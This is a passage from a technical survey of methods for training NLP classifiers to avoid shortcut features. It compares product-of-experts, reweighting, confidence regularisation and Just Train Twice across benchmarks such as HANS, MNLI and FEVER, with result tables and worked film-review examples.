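But Xiong and colleagues point out that the learned weight removes the guarantee. The debiased model can set w(x) to 0 everywhere and learn the shortcut itself, which achieves the same training loss as the intended solution. Clark and colleagues saw this happen on a question-answering dataset, where the average weight fell to 0.13 and the benefit disappeared.

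They therefore added a penalty that keeps the biased model's contribution from becoming uniform. On the question-answering data, this raised the average weight to 5.16 and the score from 42.3 to 51.8, compared with 47.2 for the plain product. But they chose the penalty's strength on the test set, and the best values ranged from 0.005 to 2 across datasets. A developer whose examples all contain the shortcut can't tune the penalty this way.

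### When the biased model is overconfident

The exactness condition also requires the biased model's probabilities to be correct, not just its predicted labels. Suppose the biased model for the film reviews gives a review with "#" odds of 99 to 1 of being positive, when the correct odds are 19 to 1. A mildly positive review with "#" has wording that is three times as likely in a positive review as in a negative one, so its odds in the training distribution are 57 to 1. Dividing by 99 to 1 leaves 57 to 99, so the debiased model classifies the review as negative. If the biased model is underconfident, some of the original shortcut remains.

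Xiong and colleagues proved that, beyond a certain threshold, the debiased model gets worse as the biased model's calibration error grows. Calibration error is the gap between the probabilities a model outputs and the actual frequencies. They also explain why debiasing lowers accuracy on data that resemble the training data. With two labels, the ideal debiased model disagrees with the best predictor for the training distribution exactly when the biased model gives that predictor's chosen label a higher probability than the predictor does. This happens with the mildly negative "#" review, where the biased model gives "positive" 95% and the best predictor gives it 79%. Debiasing therefore reduces accuracy somewhat even when the biased model is perfectly calibrated, and reduces it more when the biased model is overconfident.

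The remedy is to calibrate the biased model before step 4, for instance by dividing all its scores by a fitted constant. Xiong and colleagues tested this and a more flexible calibration method with BERT. When word overlap was the hypothesised bias, the flexible method raised the accuracy of residual fitting from 66.5% to 69.8% on HANS and from 81.8% to 83.6% on MNLI. The HANS gain is uncertain because the results without calibration had a standard deviation of 4 points over five runs.

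The gain was clearer on FEVER, a dataset in which the classifier decides whether evidence supports a claim. The biased model was given only the claim. On a test set built to make the claim alone uninformative, accuracy rose from 62.3% to 65.7%, compared with 56.5% for ordinary training.

### Training against several biases at once

Clark and colleagues train the biased model first, as do He and colleagues. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) trains both models at the same time, which is more convenient. The two models may share a sentence encoder, so the method stops the biased model's loss from changing the shared parameters. Otherwise, the encoder would learn to represent the shortcut.

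A more serious limitation is that one biased model covers only one hypothesised bias. They also address this with a joint version that multiplies the debiased model's probabilities by those of several biased models. The table gives BERT's accuracy after training on MNLI. The hard set contains MNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

| Input to the biased model | Hard set | HANS |
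|---|---|---|
| No biased model | 77.6% | 61.9% |
| Hypothesis only | 79.2% | 60.4% |
| Overlap and syntax features | 77.9% | 66.3% |
| Both, in separate biased models | 78.6% | 68.0% |

The joint version improved both results. But the product remains exact only if the biases are also independent of each other given the label. If two biased models both detect "#", the product counts it twice, giving odds of 361 to 1, and the debiased model learns to overcompensate.

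Researchers have since applied the idea to reward models, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reward models tend to prefer long answers regardless of quality. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) trains a main model jointly with a smaller biased one. Random noise in the biased model's input embeddings disrupts the meaning of the text, so that model learns mainly from length. After training, only the main model provides rewards. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and Zhu, 2025) instead fits a small model to the relation between length and reward, which need not be linear, and uses it to correct the reward model. Both methods start from the hypothesis that the bias is towards length.

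### Dropping or reweighting examples

A simpler approach is to drop every training example that the biased model gets right. He and colleagues tried this as a baseline, and it reduced accuracy on ordinary test data far more than residual fitting did. Like removing the contradictions that contain "no", it can also create a new shortcut. In the film-review example, the biased model classifies every "#" review as positive, so dropping its correct predictions leaves only negative "#" reviews.

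The reweighting method that Clark and colleagues used as a baseline is gentler. Among the "#" reviews, 95% are positive and get a weight of 0.05, while 5% are negative and get a weight of 0.95. The two groups have equal total weight, so "#" no longer predicts the label. This exact balance depends on there being only two labels.

In the Excluder data, the biased model could use the token to rule out one label but could not distinguish between the other two. It therefore gave the true label a probability of about 50% in almost every example, which made the weights nearly uniform. Reweighting raised accuracy by only 2.3 points over ordinary training, compared with 9.3 for the plain product, which uses the biased model's probabilities for all the labels rather than only the true one. Weighting by 1/p_s(y) avoids this problem in theory and, according to Xiong and colleagues, has the same optimum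 as the product.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues generalise Clark's weights to (1 − p_s(y))^γ, with γ = 2 by default, and call the method debiased focal loss. In the film-review example, this overcorrects, because the negative "#" reviews get 19 times the total weight of the positive ones. Yet on HANS, BERT scored 69.3% with focal loss and 66.3% with the product, at similar accuracy on MNLI. Evidently, the theoretically optimal method does not reliably work best with limited data.

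Residual fitting and reweighting reduce the influence of examples that the biased model can solve, but an ordinary model may already solve some of these for better reasons. In *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021) examined MNLI and FEVER examples that both a biased model and an ordinarily trained BERT got right. They deleted one token at a time and measured the change in each model's score for the true label. In about a third to a half of the examples, the two models relied on clearly different tokens. In one case, the biased model relied mainly on "never" in the hypothesis, while BERT also used "worked" in the premise. They conclude that giving such examples less weight wastes training data, but note that BERT may have used a different shortcut.

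### Confidence regularisation

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, found that this loss of training signal largely explains why the product method lowers accuracy on MNLI. The debiased model's additional errors were mostly on examples the biased model could solve. Adding the biased model back at test time restored MNLI accuracy but returned HANS accuracy to its original low level.

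Their alternative, confidence regularisation, keeps all examples but teaches the classifier to be less certain about the biased ones. It first trains a teacher, an ordinary classifier with the same architecture as the final one. It then changes the teacher's probabilities p_t for each training example to

p_t(k | x)^(1−β) / Σⱼ p_t(j | x)^(1−β), where β = p_s(y).

The final classifier learns to reproduce these softened probabilities. If the teacher outputs (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and β is 0.9, the target becomes about (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). If β is close to 0, the target is almost the same as the teacher's output.

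| Method | HANS |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.1% |
| Learned-Mixin | 64.9% |
| Plain product | 69.2% |
| Confidence regularisation | 69.1% |

On MNLI, the product lowered test accuracy by 1.6 points, while confidence regularisation preserved it. Part of the improvement on HANS came from learning from a teacher, since the same procedure reached 64.4% without softening the teacher's predictions.

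Softening never changes which label has the highest probability, so a classifier that reproduced its targets exactly would make the same choices as the teacher. Any improvement must come from how the classifier generalises from the softened targets. This makes the preserved accuracy on MNLI unsurprising, but it also means that confidence regularisation has no counterpart to the exactness condition of residual fitting.

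Confidence regularisation works less well when most of the training data are biased. In a dataset of question pairs from the website Quora, the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Word overlap alone is enough to label almost 80% of the training examples correctly, and in 53% the biased model gives the correct label a probability above 0.8, compared with 12% on MNLI. Most of the softened targets are therefore almost uniform. On a test set of pairs with high word overlap, confidence regularisation raised accuracy on pairs with different meanings only from 9.8% to 19.8%. The product raised it to 49.9%, but lowered accuracy on pairs with the same meaning from 96.9% to 71.0%, while confidence regularisation lowered it to 91.0%.

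## How much residual fitting depends on the right hypothesis

Residual fitting corrects only for what the biased model has learned, so its success should depend on the developer's guess about the bias. He and colleagues tested this by training the same classifiers with three different biased models. They also added a shortcut of known strength to see how precise the guess has to be.

### Three guesses about the bias

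The biased models differ in what they receive as input:

- HYPO is a BERT classifier that reads only the hypothesis sentence.
- CBOW ("continuous bag of words") adds up the word embeddings of each sentence, so it has information about which words occur but not about their order.
- HAND uses handcrafted features: the words that the hypothesis shares with the premise, the words it doesn't share, the degree of overlap, whether "not" or "n't" occurs, and the difference in length.

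HYPO, CBOW and HAND all predict the label much better than they should. On MNLI, HYPO was right in 52.5% of cases, CBOW in 66.1% and HAND in 65.4%, compared with 35.4% for always guessing the most common label.

The three debiased models were BERT, ESIM and DA (Decomposable Attention). ESIM is an older recurrent network that reads the sentences in order. DA, the weakest of the three, matches the words of one sentence with those of the other and ignores word order.

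### A label leaked into the hypothesis

The planted shortcut was a label name placed before each SNLI hypothesis, as in "neutral and A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family". The leak rate is the share of training examples deliberately given the correct name instead of a random one. All names in the test set were random.

Using HYPO as the biased model simulates a developer who suspects that something is wrong with the hypothesis sentences but doesn't know what. Ordinary training worked well until the leak affected more than about 60% of the examples. At 90%, its accuracy was about 20 points lower. With residual fitting, the largest fall was about 5 points.

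A rough guess about the location of the bias was therefore enough. But with little or no leakage, residual fitting was less accurate than ordinary training, because HYPO also learns useful information from the hypothesis and the debiased model can't fully recover it. He and colleagues also trained a classifier on only the examples without a deliberate leak, which requires knowing exactly what the shortcut is. This classifier did better than residual fitting with HYPO. Its accuracy also dropped at high leak rates, but only because few training examples remained.

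He and colleagues regard this comparison as the best case for residual fitting, in which the biased model predicts the leaked examples perfectly and guesses on the others. But a biased model that reads only the label's name can't tell a leaked name from a random one. At a leak rate of 90%, the name is correct in about 93% of examples, including the random ones that happen to be right, so the model would always give the named label a probability of about 93%. Residual fitting doesn't need to distinguish the two kinds of example, however. Given the label, the name is independent of the rest of the text, so the product is exact if the biased model's probabilities are correct.

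When every training example leaked its label, no method did better than guessing on the test set. Nothing in ordinary training favours the meaning of the sentences over the label's name, and a biased model that is always right leaves no residual to fit. He et al. conclude that this case requires more information, such as new data or altered examples. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a related result for ordinary training in a simplified setting: the spurious feature inevitably dominates if its correlation with the label is as strong as possible.

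### Word overlap in HANS

The next test used a shortcut that occurs naturally in MNLI. The classifiers trained on MNLI and then labelled the HANS pairs, whose non-entailment examples come in three kinds:

- Lexical overlap: "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor".
- Subsequence: "The senator near the lawyer danced" does not entail "The lawyer danced".
- Constituent: "The lawyers resigned, or the artist slept" does not entail "The artist slept".

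*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) reuses these three subsets to test large language models.

He and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine how many examples of a class a model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 0 for non-entailment and 66.7 for entailment. These are the scores for non-entailment:

| Model | Training | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
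|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| BERT | Residual fitting, HYPO | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 |
| BERT | Residual fitting, CBOW | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 |
| BERT | Residual fitting, HAND | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 |
| ESIM | Ordinary | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| ESIM | Residual fitting, HYPO | 10.5 | 16.3 | 29.3 |
| ESIM | Residual fitting, CBOW | 14.4 | 20.1 | 22.7 |
| ESIM | Residual fitting, HAND | 19.6 | 39.4 | 48.3 |
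| DA | Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| DA | Residual fitting, HYPO | 1.7 | 5.5 | 8.4 |
| DA | Residual fitting, CBOW | 7.2 | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| DA | Residual fitting, HAND | 27.1 | 44.9 | 48.3 |

HAND should be the right hypothesis here, since the HAND biased model labels every HANS pair as entailment. It was the best choice in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception was BERT on lexical overlap, where HYPO did better. He and colleagues say HYPO helps less overall because the hypothesis sentence alone contains no information about its overlap with the premise, but this makes HYPO's large improvement for BERT harder to explain.

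Later experiments suggest that this exception is unreliable. In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) trained BERT with the same product of probabilities. A biased model based on word overlap raised accuracy on HANS from 63.8% to 71.0%, while one given only the hypothesis left it at 63.8%. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found a slight drop with a hypothesis-only model.

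HANS scores also vary widely between training runs. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained BERT on MNLI with five random seeds. Without debiasing, its accuracy on the non-entailment pairs with lexical overlap averaged 38.9%, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points. The F1 score of 7.8 in He and colleagues' experiment means their BERT found only about 4% of these pairs. They report no standard deviations, so the order of HYPO and HAND on this subset could be due to chance.

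Some of DA's gain on lexical overlap probably comes from predicting "entailment" less often in general, because DA ignores word order and cannot distinguish "The doctor visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctor". Its F1 score for entailment fell from 66.6 to 60.5. For BERT with HAND, that score rose from 67.2 to 77.4, so BERT did get better at distinguishing the two classes.

Dropping the examples that a biased model gets right mostly changed which label BERT tended to predict. When He and colleagues used CBOW as the biased model, BERT scored 66.4 on non-entailment cases with lexical overlap but 5.4 on entailment cases. ESIM trained this way on SNLI scored 22.2% on the ordinary test set, below the 34.2% from always guessing the same label, evidently because it had learned to avoid whichever label the words suggested.

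### Negation and length

He and colleagues also used stress tests that append a distracting phrase to MNLI examples. One adds "false is not true", so a model that treats negation as a sign of contradiction will miss many entailments. Another adds "true is true", which reduces word overlap. The table gives BERT's F1 scores for entailment.

| Training | Added negation | Reduced overlap |
|---|---|---|
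| Ordinary | 2.4 | 19.2 |
| Residual fitting, HYPO | 7.3 | 27.5 |
| Residual fitting, CBOW | 17.9 | 18.3 |
| Residual fitting, HAND | 4.3 | 15.0 |

HAND includes features for negation and overlap, but it hardly helped with negation and made the overlap result worse. He et al. suspect that the appended phrases also confuse models in other ways. The HAND biased model, which relies directly on these features, scored 37.5 on the negation test and 56.7 on the overlap test. If the features were the main problem, this model should have done worse than BERT.

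The biased model may also give little weight to a feature in its input. Residual fitting corrects for a feature only to the extent that the biased model uses it, and HAND can use many other features to predict the label.

HAND's length feature did not improve results on a stress test for length. But ordinary BERT already scored 83.8 for entailment on that test, so there was little to correct.

One improvement had no obvious connection to any of the hypotheses. On a stress test with antonyms, ordinary BERT scored 66.0 for contradiction, and residual fitting raised this to between 75.3 and 76.0, whichever of the three biased models was used. He et al. suggest that the gain is a by-product of training more on difficult examples. Some of the benefit of residual fitting may not depend on the exact hypothesis.

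### Broad and weak hypotheses

One might try to be safe by giving the biased model as much information as possible. But if it learns things that are useful for the task, the debiased model has less reason to learn them. The effect is visible in accuracy on ordinary MNLI data:

| Training | BERT | ESIM | DA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 78.1% | 72.2% |
| Residual fitting, HYPO | 84.3% | 75.0% | 68.6% |
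| Residual fitting, CBOW | 82.1% | 68.8% | 56.3% |
| Residual fitting, HAND | 81.7% | 68.9% | 58.8% |

CBOW is a very broad hypothesis because the words in two sentences are strong evidence of how their meanings are related, even without word order. DA can use little else, so it lost 16 points. On SNLI, where CBOW alone reached 81.2%, DA fell from 85.3% to 62.6%. BERT lost only 2.4 points on MNLI because it can learn from word order and context. So how broad a hypothesis can safely be depends on the capacity of the debiased model.

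A hypothesis can also be correct but hardly worth acting on. Liu and colleagues trained a biased model on sentence lengths, which predict the label slightly: the model's accuracy on MNLI was 41.3%, about 6 points higher than a constant guess. When they used it for debiasing, BERT's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 82.7% on the length stress test, but fell from 63.8% to 59.5% on HANS and from 83.5% to 80.9% on MNLI.

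Adding more hypotheses did not solve this problem. When Liu and colleagues multiplied in the biased models for overlap, hypothesis and length together, HANS accuracy was 61.5%, lower than without debiasing. They got 72.5% by combining the predictions of three models, each debiased separately by reweighting, but this requires running all three at test time. A larger pretrained model, RoBERTa-large, did better than any of these methods, scoring 80.0% on HANS with ordinary training.

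### Reliance on a second shortcut

Even when the hypothesis about one shortcut is exactly right, the debiased model can still use another. *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (Ravichander, Stacey and Rei, 2023) studied this with six small datasets, each with two planted shortcuts. The targeted shortcut was a single symbol or word. For example, in the three number tasks, a "1" anywhere in the input indicated one label and a "2" indicated the other. The hidden shortcut was an overlap between the two input sequences, such as the same last number in both.

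The biased model relied only on the targeted shortcut and gave both labels a probability of 50% when the shortcut was absent. Ravichander and colleagues then measured how often BERT's predictions matched the label that each shortcut indicated, on test data where the shortcuts were independent of the correct label. A value of 0.5 means the shortcut had no influence, and 1 means the predictions always matched the label it indicated. Each cell shows the result for ordinary training, then for the product.

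| Task | Follows the symbol or word | Follows the overlap | Accuracy without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the first numbers | 0.986 → 0.502 | 0.534 → 0.603 | 94.5% → 94.0% |
| Compare sums of five numbers | 0.978 → 0.499 | 0.606 → 0.627 | 83.0% → 80.8% |
| Check sums for divisibility by 7, 11 or 13 | 0.979 → 0.502 | 0.687 → 0.992 | 49.9% → 50.0% |
| Tell synonyms from antonyms | 0.902 → 0.495 | 0.750 → 1.000 | 67.6% → 70.1% |
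| Apply "and" and "or" | 0.847 → 0.495 | 0.637 → 0.746 | 100% → 93.8% |
| Resolve a pronoun using common sense | 0.924 → 0.477 | 0.727 → 1.000 | 50.2% → 50.6% |

Ordinary BERT got 94.5% right when comparing the first numbers without any shortcut, but it followed the symbol almost every time one was present. The product removed this dependence with almost no loss of accuracy, which is a strong result for a symbol-level shortcut that the developer has identified exactly.

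But reliance on the overlap increased in all six tasks and became almost total in three. Residual fitting should have this effect, because the overlap predicts the label and the biased model doesn't account for it. If BERT can't learn to check divisibility, the overlap is the only useful feature left. Part of the increase may also come from how the experiment measured reliance. While the symbol decides most predictions, the overlap can have little effect on them, even if BERT has already learned it. In either case, a developer who tests only for the symbol will conclude that the debiasing worked.

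Confidence regularisation was less prone to this switch and reduced reliance on the overlap in three tasks. But it often left more reliance on the targeted shortcut, with a value of 0.683 on the pronoun task.

Ravichander and colleagues also trained on versions of the datasets without the hidden shortcut, so the hypothesis covered every planted shortcut. BERT still performed at chance on divisibility and pronouns. The product raised accuracy from 86.7% to 95.2% for comparing first numbers, but lowered it from 85.3% to 69.8% for comparing sums. Removing the incentive to use a shortcut thus doesn't ensure that a model learns the task.

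These datasets are artificial and small, with only 2,080 training examples for the pronoun task, so the failures on difficult tasks may not apply to models that can already solve those tasks. Ravichander and colleagues tested DeBERTa-large, a stronger model than BERT, only on the three language tasks, where it behaved similarly.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback can have a similar problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token of the answer. The answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, while its multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. The penalty caused both problems, since training without it left confidence and accuracy at their original levels.

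A length penalty, like residual fitting, targets one hypothesised bias and leaves correlated ones available. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed evaluation dataset can distinguish a successful correction from a shift to another bias. The difference appears only in the answers the model produces after training on the corrected reward. None of the 30 published works they reviewed on reducing such biases reported the evidence needed to rule out a shift.

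A model can also do better on a new dataset without relying less on a spurious feature. *Think Twice* (2023) measured how much question-answering models relied on particular spurious features and found that some debiasing methods improved performance on other datasets without reducing this reliance, possibly because the datasets share the same biases. Testing a hypothesis about a bias therefore requires varying the suspected feature directly.

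### Biases that become easier to read

A debiased model may stop using a feature but still represent it. Mendelson and Belinkov trained linear probes on the representations of debiased BERT models to predict, for example, whether all words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. Their measure of how easily a probe could extract this information was compression, which is the number of bits needed to transmit the correct answers without the probe divided by the number needed with it. A compression of 1 means that the probe saves no bits.

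The table gives results on MNLI for biased models that used overlap features. The accuracy columns are for non-entailment pairs from the matching part of HANS.

| Training | Compression, overlap | Accuracy, lexical overlap | Compression, subsequence | Accuracy, subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | no test | 1.9 | no test |
| Ordinary | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Product | 4.0 | 65.3% | 4.2 | 17.4% |
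| Debiased focal loss | 4.0 | 67.4% | 4.4 | 28.4% |

The debiased models relied less on overlap, but a probe could extract it more easily. The effect was even clearer for negation words in SNLI, where the product with a hypothesis-only biased model raised compression from 3.48 to 5.23 and accuracy on the hard test set from 80.5% to 82.4%. Compression also rose when Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened the debiasing by increasing γ in the focal loss, which further reduces the weight of biased examples. Nine other linguistic properties, such as tense, became only slightly easier to extract, so the debiased representations were not simply more informative overall.

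The size of the effect varied. In FEVER, compression for negation words rose only from 2.97 to 3.00 with the product. Mendelson and Belinkov also correlated the gain in compression with the gain in accuracy on challenge data. The correlation was positive (0.29 to 0.76) for six of seven combinations of bias and dataset, and negative for negation in MNLI. But each correlation rests on only six to eight models, and none would be statistically significant on its own at the 5% level. The evidence that debiasing often makes a bias easier to extract is therefore stronger than the evidence that more successful debiasing makes it even easier to extract.

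*Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) repeated these probing tests and again found that existing debiasing methods made several biases in MNLI easier to extract. Its own method, DCT, made them harder to extract, so debiasing does not always make biases easier to extract.

One possible explanation is that the debiased model needs the feature to compensate for it. In the experiment by Clark and colleagues with dependent features, the debiased model learned the opposite of the planted shortcut, which it could only do by recognising the token. Overlap and negation are also relevant to the meaning of a sentence pair, so a model has to represent them to interpret the pair correctly. Mendelson and Belinkov note that greater extractability is not necessarily bad. But they did not test an arbitrary marker such as "#", and Joshi and colleagues found that training on balanced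 data made "!!" harder to extract.

These results matter to anyone who wants the feature itself removed, though they don't contradict He and colleagues, who never aimed to delete the features. Suppose a company debiases a classifier against gender and then gives its internal representations to another team. If that team trained a new classifier on data in which gender predicts the label, the new classifier could still use the gender information, which might even be more accessible than before.

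*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) warns about such reuse, arguing that a language model remains biased if debiasing improves its predictions but doesn't reduce compression for gender, a measure of how easily gender can be extracted from its representations. But it also found that a classifier trained on balanced data can be much less biased even when the representations still encode gender. The remaining gender information is therefore most dangerous when the data for the new task contain the old correlation.

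### Where the hypotheses come from

He and colleagues acknowledge that their improvements "largely rely on task-specific prior knowledge". The features in HAND, for instance, came from an earlier analysis of models' errors on natural language inference. Someone had to discover how those models failed before a developer could build a biased model that failed the same way.

More recent methods can automate part of this work. *DBR* (2025) selects the words in MNLI that are most strongly associated with particular labels and trains a small biased model on only those words. The developer no longer has to list the words but still has to assume that individual words carry the bias. Such a list could include a marker like "#" but not a relation between two sentences, such as word overlap.

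## Methods that do not name the bias in advance

Most of the biased models described so far have restricted inputs, such as the hypothesis alone or a list of words, so the developer has to guess where the shortcut lies. Another option is to let the biased model read the whole input but limit how well it can learn. This doesn't require guessing the feature, but it assumes that shortcuts are easier to learn than the task. If they are, the model should learn mostly shortcuts.

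### Training the biased model on very little data

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, tested this guess by adding a digit before the hypothesis in 30% of MNLI's training examples. Each digit stood for one label, and it matched the correct label in 60% to 90% of these examples, depending on the version of the data. Early in training, BERT scored 100% on test examples where the digit was always correct and almost 0% where it was always wrong.

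Their biased model is therefore a second copy of BERT, trained for three passes on only 2,000 MNLI examples. They used three passes because a model trained for one pass on 5,000 examples gave its chosen label a probability of only about 0.4. They chose the number of examples and passes so that the biased model was right on 60% to 70% of the remaining training examples and made more than 90% of its predictions with confidence above 0.9. Choosing them this way requires no examples of the shortcut, but it makes the biased model badly overconfident, so the exactness condition of residual fitting does not hold.

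The rest of the procedure is the same as with a hypothesised bias. The table compares biased models built around word overlap with biased models trained on little data. The Quora columns give F1 scores for question pairs that share many words but differ in meaning.

| Method | HANS, overlap named | HANS, no bias named | Quora, overlap named | Quora, no bias named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.5% | 61.5% | 17.6 | 17.6 |
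| Reweighting | 69.2% | 68.6% | 51.2 | 69.9 |
| Product | 67.9% | 68.5% | 61.2 | 69.4 |
| Confidence regularisation | 69.1% | 67.7% | 30.9 | 33.1 |

Leaving the bias unnamed therefore worsened results only slightly on HANS and improved them on Quora. But the biased model also learns some of the task, and on ordinary MNLI data the product of experts lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 80.7%, about 2.2 points below the version with a named bias.

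HANS and the Quora test both target word overlap, a bias that was well known by 2020. Accuracy on four other inference datasets is a better test for unknown biases. With confidence regularisation, the version that does not name the bias in advance was more accurate than ordinary training on all four, by 1.1 points on average. The version aimed at word overlap was more accurate than ordinary training on two and slightly less accurate on the other two.

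Utama and colleagues also tried to recover accuracy on ordinary data by gradually reducing the biased model's influence during training. When its influence fell to zero, the improvement on the Quora test disappeared. A model can therefore still learn a shortcut late in training, even after learning not to rely on it.

### Using a small biased model

Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, limited the size of the biased model instead. They trained TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters, on all of MNLI, and it reached 67% accuracy. The debiased model was BERT, which has 110 million parameters.

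Sanh and colleagues categorised 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence to find out what it had learned. In 43% of them, it had predicted "contradiction" for a hypothesis with a negation, and in another 43%, "entailment" for a pair with many words in common. TinyBERT had therefore learned the two best-known biases in MNLI. They also noticed that words such as "dull" and "boring" often led it to predict "contradiction", but did not pursue this.

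Training BERT against TinyBERT with a product of experts raised accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS from 26.7% to 56.4%. Accuracy fell from 98.1% to 81.1% on the entailment half and from 84.5% to 81.4% on MNLI. It hardly changed on the MNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. On the FEVER test set designed to make the claim uninformative, the method raised accuracy from 55.1% to 60.0%. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used a biased model that read only the claim and raised accuracy from 56.5% to 66.3%, so a correct hypothesis about the bias still gives an advantage.

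The result also depends on the biased model's size. With a biased model of 41 million parameters, BERT scored 97% on the non-entailment half of HANS but 3% on the other half, and 28% on MNLI, which is worse than guessing. At that size, the biased model had learned to solve most of MNLI, so BERT got most of its training signal from the examples the biased model got wrong. The biased model must therefore be too small to learn the task but large enough to learn the shortcut, and a developer who does not know the shortcut can only estimate which sizes meet both conditions.

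### Repeating the first model's errors

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a simpler procedure:

1. Train an ordinary classifier for a limited number of steps T.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong. These form the error set E.
3. Train a new classifier on all the data, with each example in E repeated λ times.

The first classifier has to stop early because a large network can eventually memorise its training data, which would leave the error set empty.

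The scores are worst-group accuracies, meaning the accuracy on the group for which the classifier is least accurate. For MNLI, each group combines a label with the presence or absence of negation words in the hypothesis. The other datasets were online comments (toxic or not, with mentions of demographic groups as the spurious feature), photographs of birds (waterbird or landbird, with the background as the spurious feature) and CelebA photographs (blond or not, with gender as the spurious feature). The last column is for group DRO, which minimises the worst group's loss and needs a group label for every training example.

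| Dataset | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| Online comments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |
| Birds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |

The gain was smallest on MNLI, where the error set was also least precise. The worst group made up only 2.2% of the MNLI error set, compared with 1.0% of the whole training set. On the bird dataset, it made up 19.1% of the error set, compared with 1.2% of the training set.

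Liu and colleagues needed to know the spurious feature to tune Just Train Twice, because they chose T, λ and the other settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, lower than with ordinary training. A small labelled set can be enough, since 119 validation examples worked as well as the full set on Waterbirds.

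### Frequent, rare and perfect markers

All three methods should work against "#" if it is frequent and an imperfect predictor. Suppose "#" occurs in 30% of 400,000 film reviews, and 95% of the reviews with "#" are positive. A random sample of 2,000 reviews contains about 600 with "#", enough for a biased model to learn from. If the first classifier in Just Train Twice labels every "#" review positive, its error set contains all the negative "#" reviews. With λ = 19, positive and negative "#" reviews have equal weight. With λ = 100, the negative ones outweigh the positive ones by about five to one, and "#" becomes a shortcut to the negative label. The right λ depends on the strength of the shortcut, which is another reason the method needs labelled validation data.

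If "#" occurs in only 0.1% of the reviews, a sample of 2,000 contains two such reviews on average and none about 14% of the time, so the biased model is unlikely to learn the marker. The debiased model trains on all 400 reviews with "#", which may be enough to learn it, and the product does not correct for this. TinyBERT also trains on all 400, but with its few parameters it has to fit many patterns that are more common.

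These methods also miss shortcuts that are learned slowly, for a similar reason. In the experiments by Ravichander and colleagues, for example, a biased model with little training would probably learn the planted symbol but not the overlap.

At the other extreme, the marker is so reliable that the biased model makes hardly any errors. If 10,000 reviews contain "#" and 99.9% of them are positive, only ten are exceptions, and Just Train Twice can only repeat those same ten texts. Sanh and colleagues observed this effect with digits planted before MNLI hypotheses. Their product of experts did better than ordinary training when the digit was correct in at least 60% of the examples, but its accuracy also dropped as the proportion approached 100%. If the marker is perfect, the biased model makes no errors to learn from, and the outcome is the same as He and colleagues found when every example leaked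 its label.

### Training sets without counterexamples

Most real shortcuts are not a single symbol, so it is harder to count the exceptions in the training data. In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) removed as many exceptions as they could find to test how well models cope without them. They propose this as an evaluation method and do not recommend collecting biased data. The opposite approach, filtering out biased examples, can leave subtle biases that are then harder to measure, and their method addresses this problem.

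One of their three ways to find exceptions is to cluster the training examples by their representations in a fine-tuned RoBERTa model. The most common label in each cluster counts as the biased answer, and examples with other labels count as exceptions. The method removes the exceptions from the training set and all other examples from the test set. For MNLI, this left 79% of the training data.

They then applied the reweighting version of Utama and colleagues' method to RoBERTa-large. The table gives accuracy on the exceptions in the test data.

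| Training | MNLI | Quora |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 71.9% | 73.5% |
| Random subset of the same size | 71.9% | 71.8% |
| Without exceptions | 50.5% | 31.3% |
| Without exceptions, with reweighting | 50.7% | 33.1% |

The reweighting brought almost no improvement. This would be expected if such methods work by increasing the influence of exceptions, since hardly any were left in the training data. On the original MNLI test data, RoBERTa trained without exceptions still scored about 88%, compared with 90.4% after training on everything, so a developer who looked only at that score would see little difference.

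Removing every identifiable counterexample creates harsher conditions than most real situations. When Reif and Schwartz put a fifth of them back, ordinary training recovered about half of the lost accuracy. A few counterexamples therefore help considerably, even without a special training method.

### When most examples contain no shortcut

A shortcut can also be too rare in a different sense, because most of the training examples don't contain it. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, describe a biased dataset with two quantities:

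- The magnitude of a feature's bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the label frequencies in the whole dataset and those among examples with the feature.
- The prevalence of bias is the share of examples that contain any feature whose magnitude exceeds a chosen threshold.

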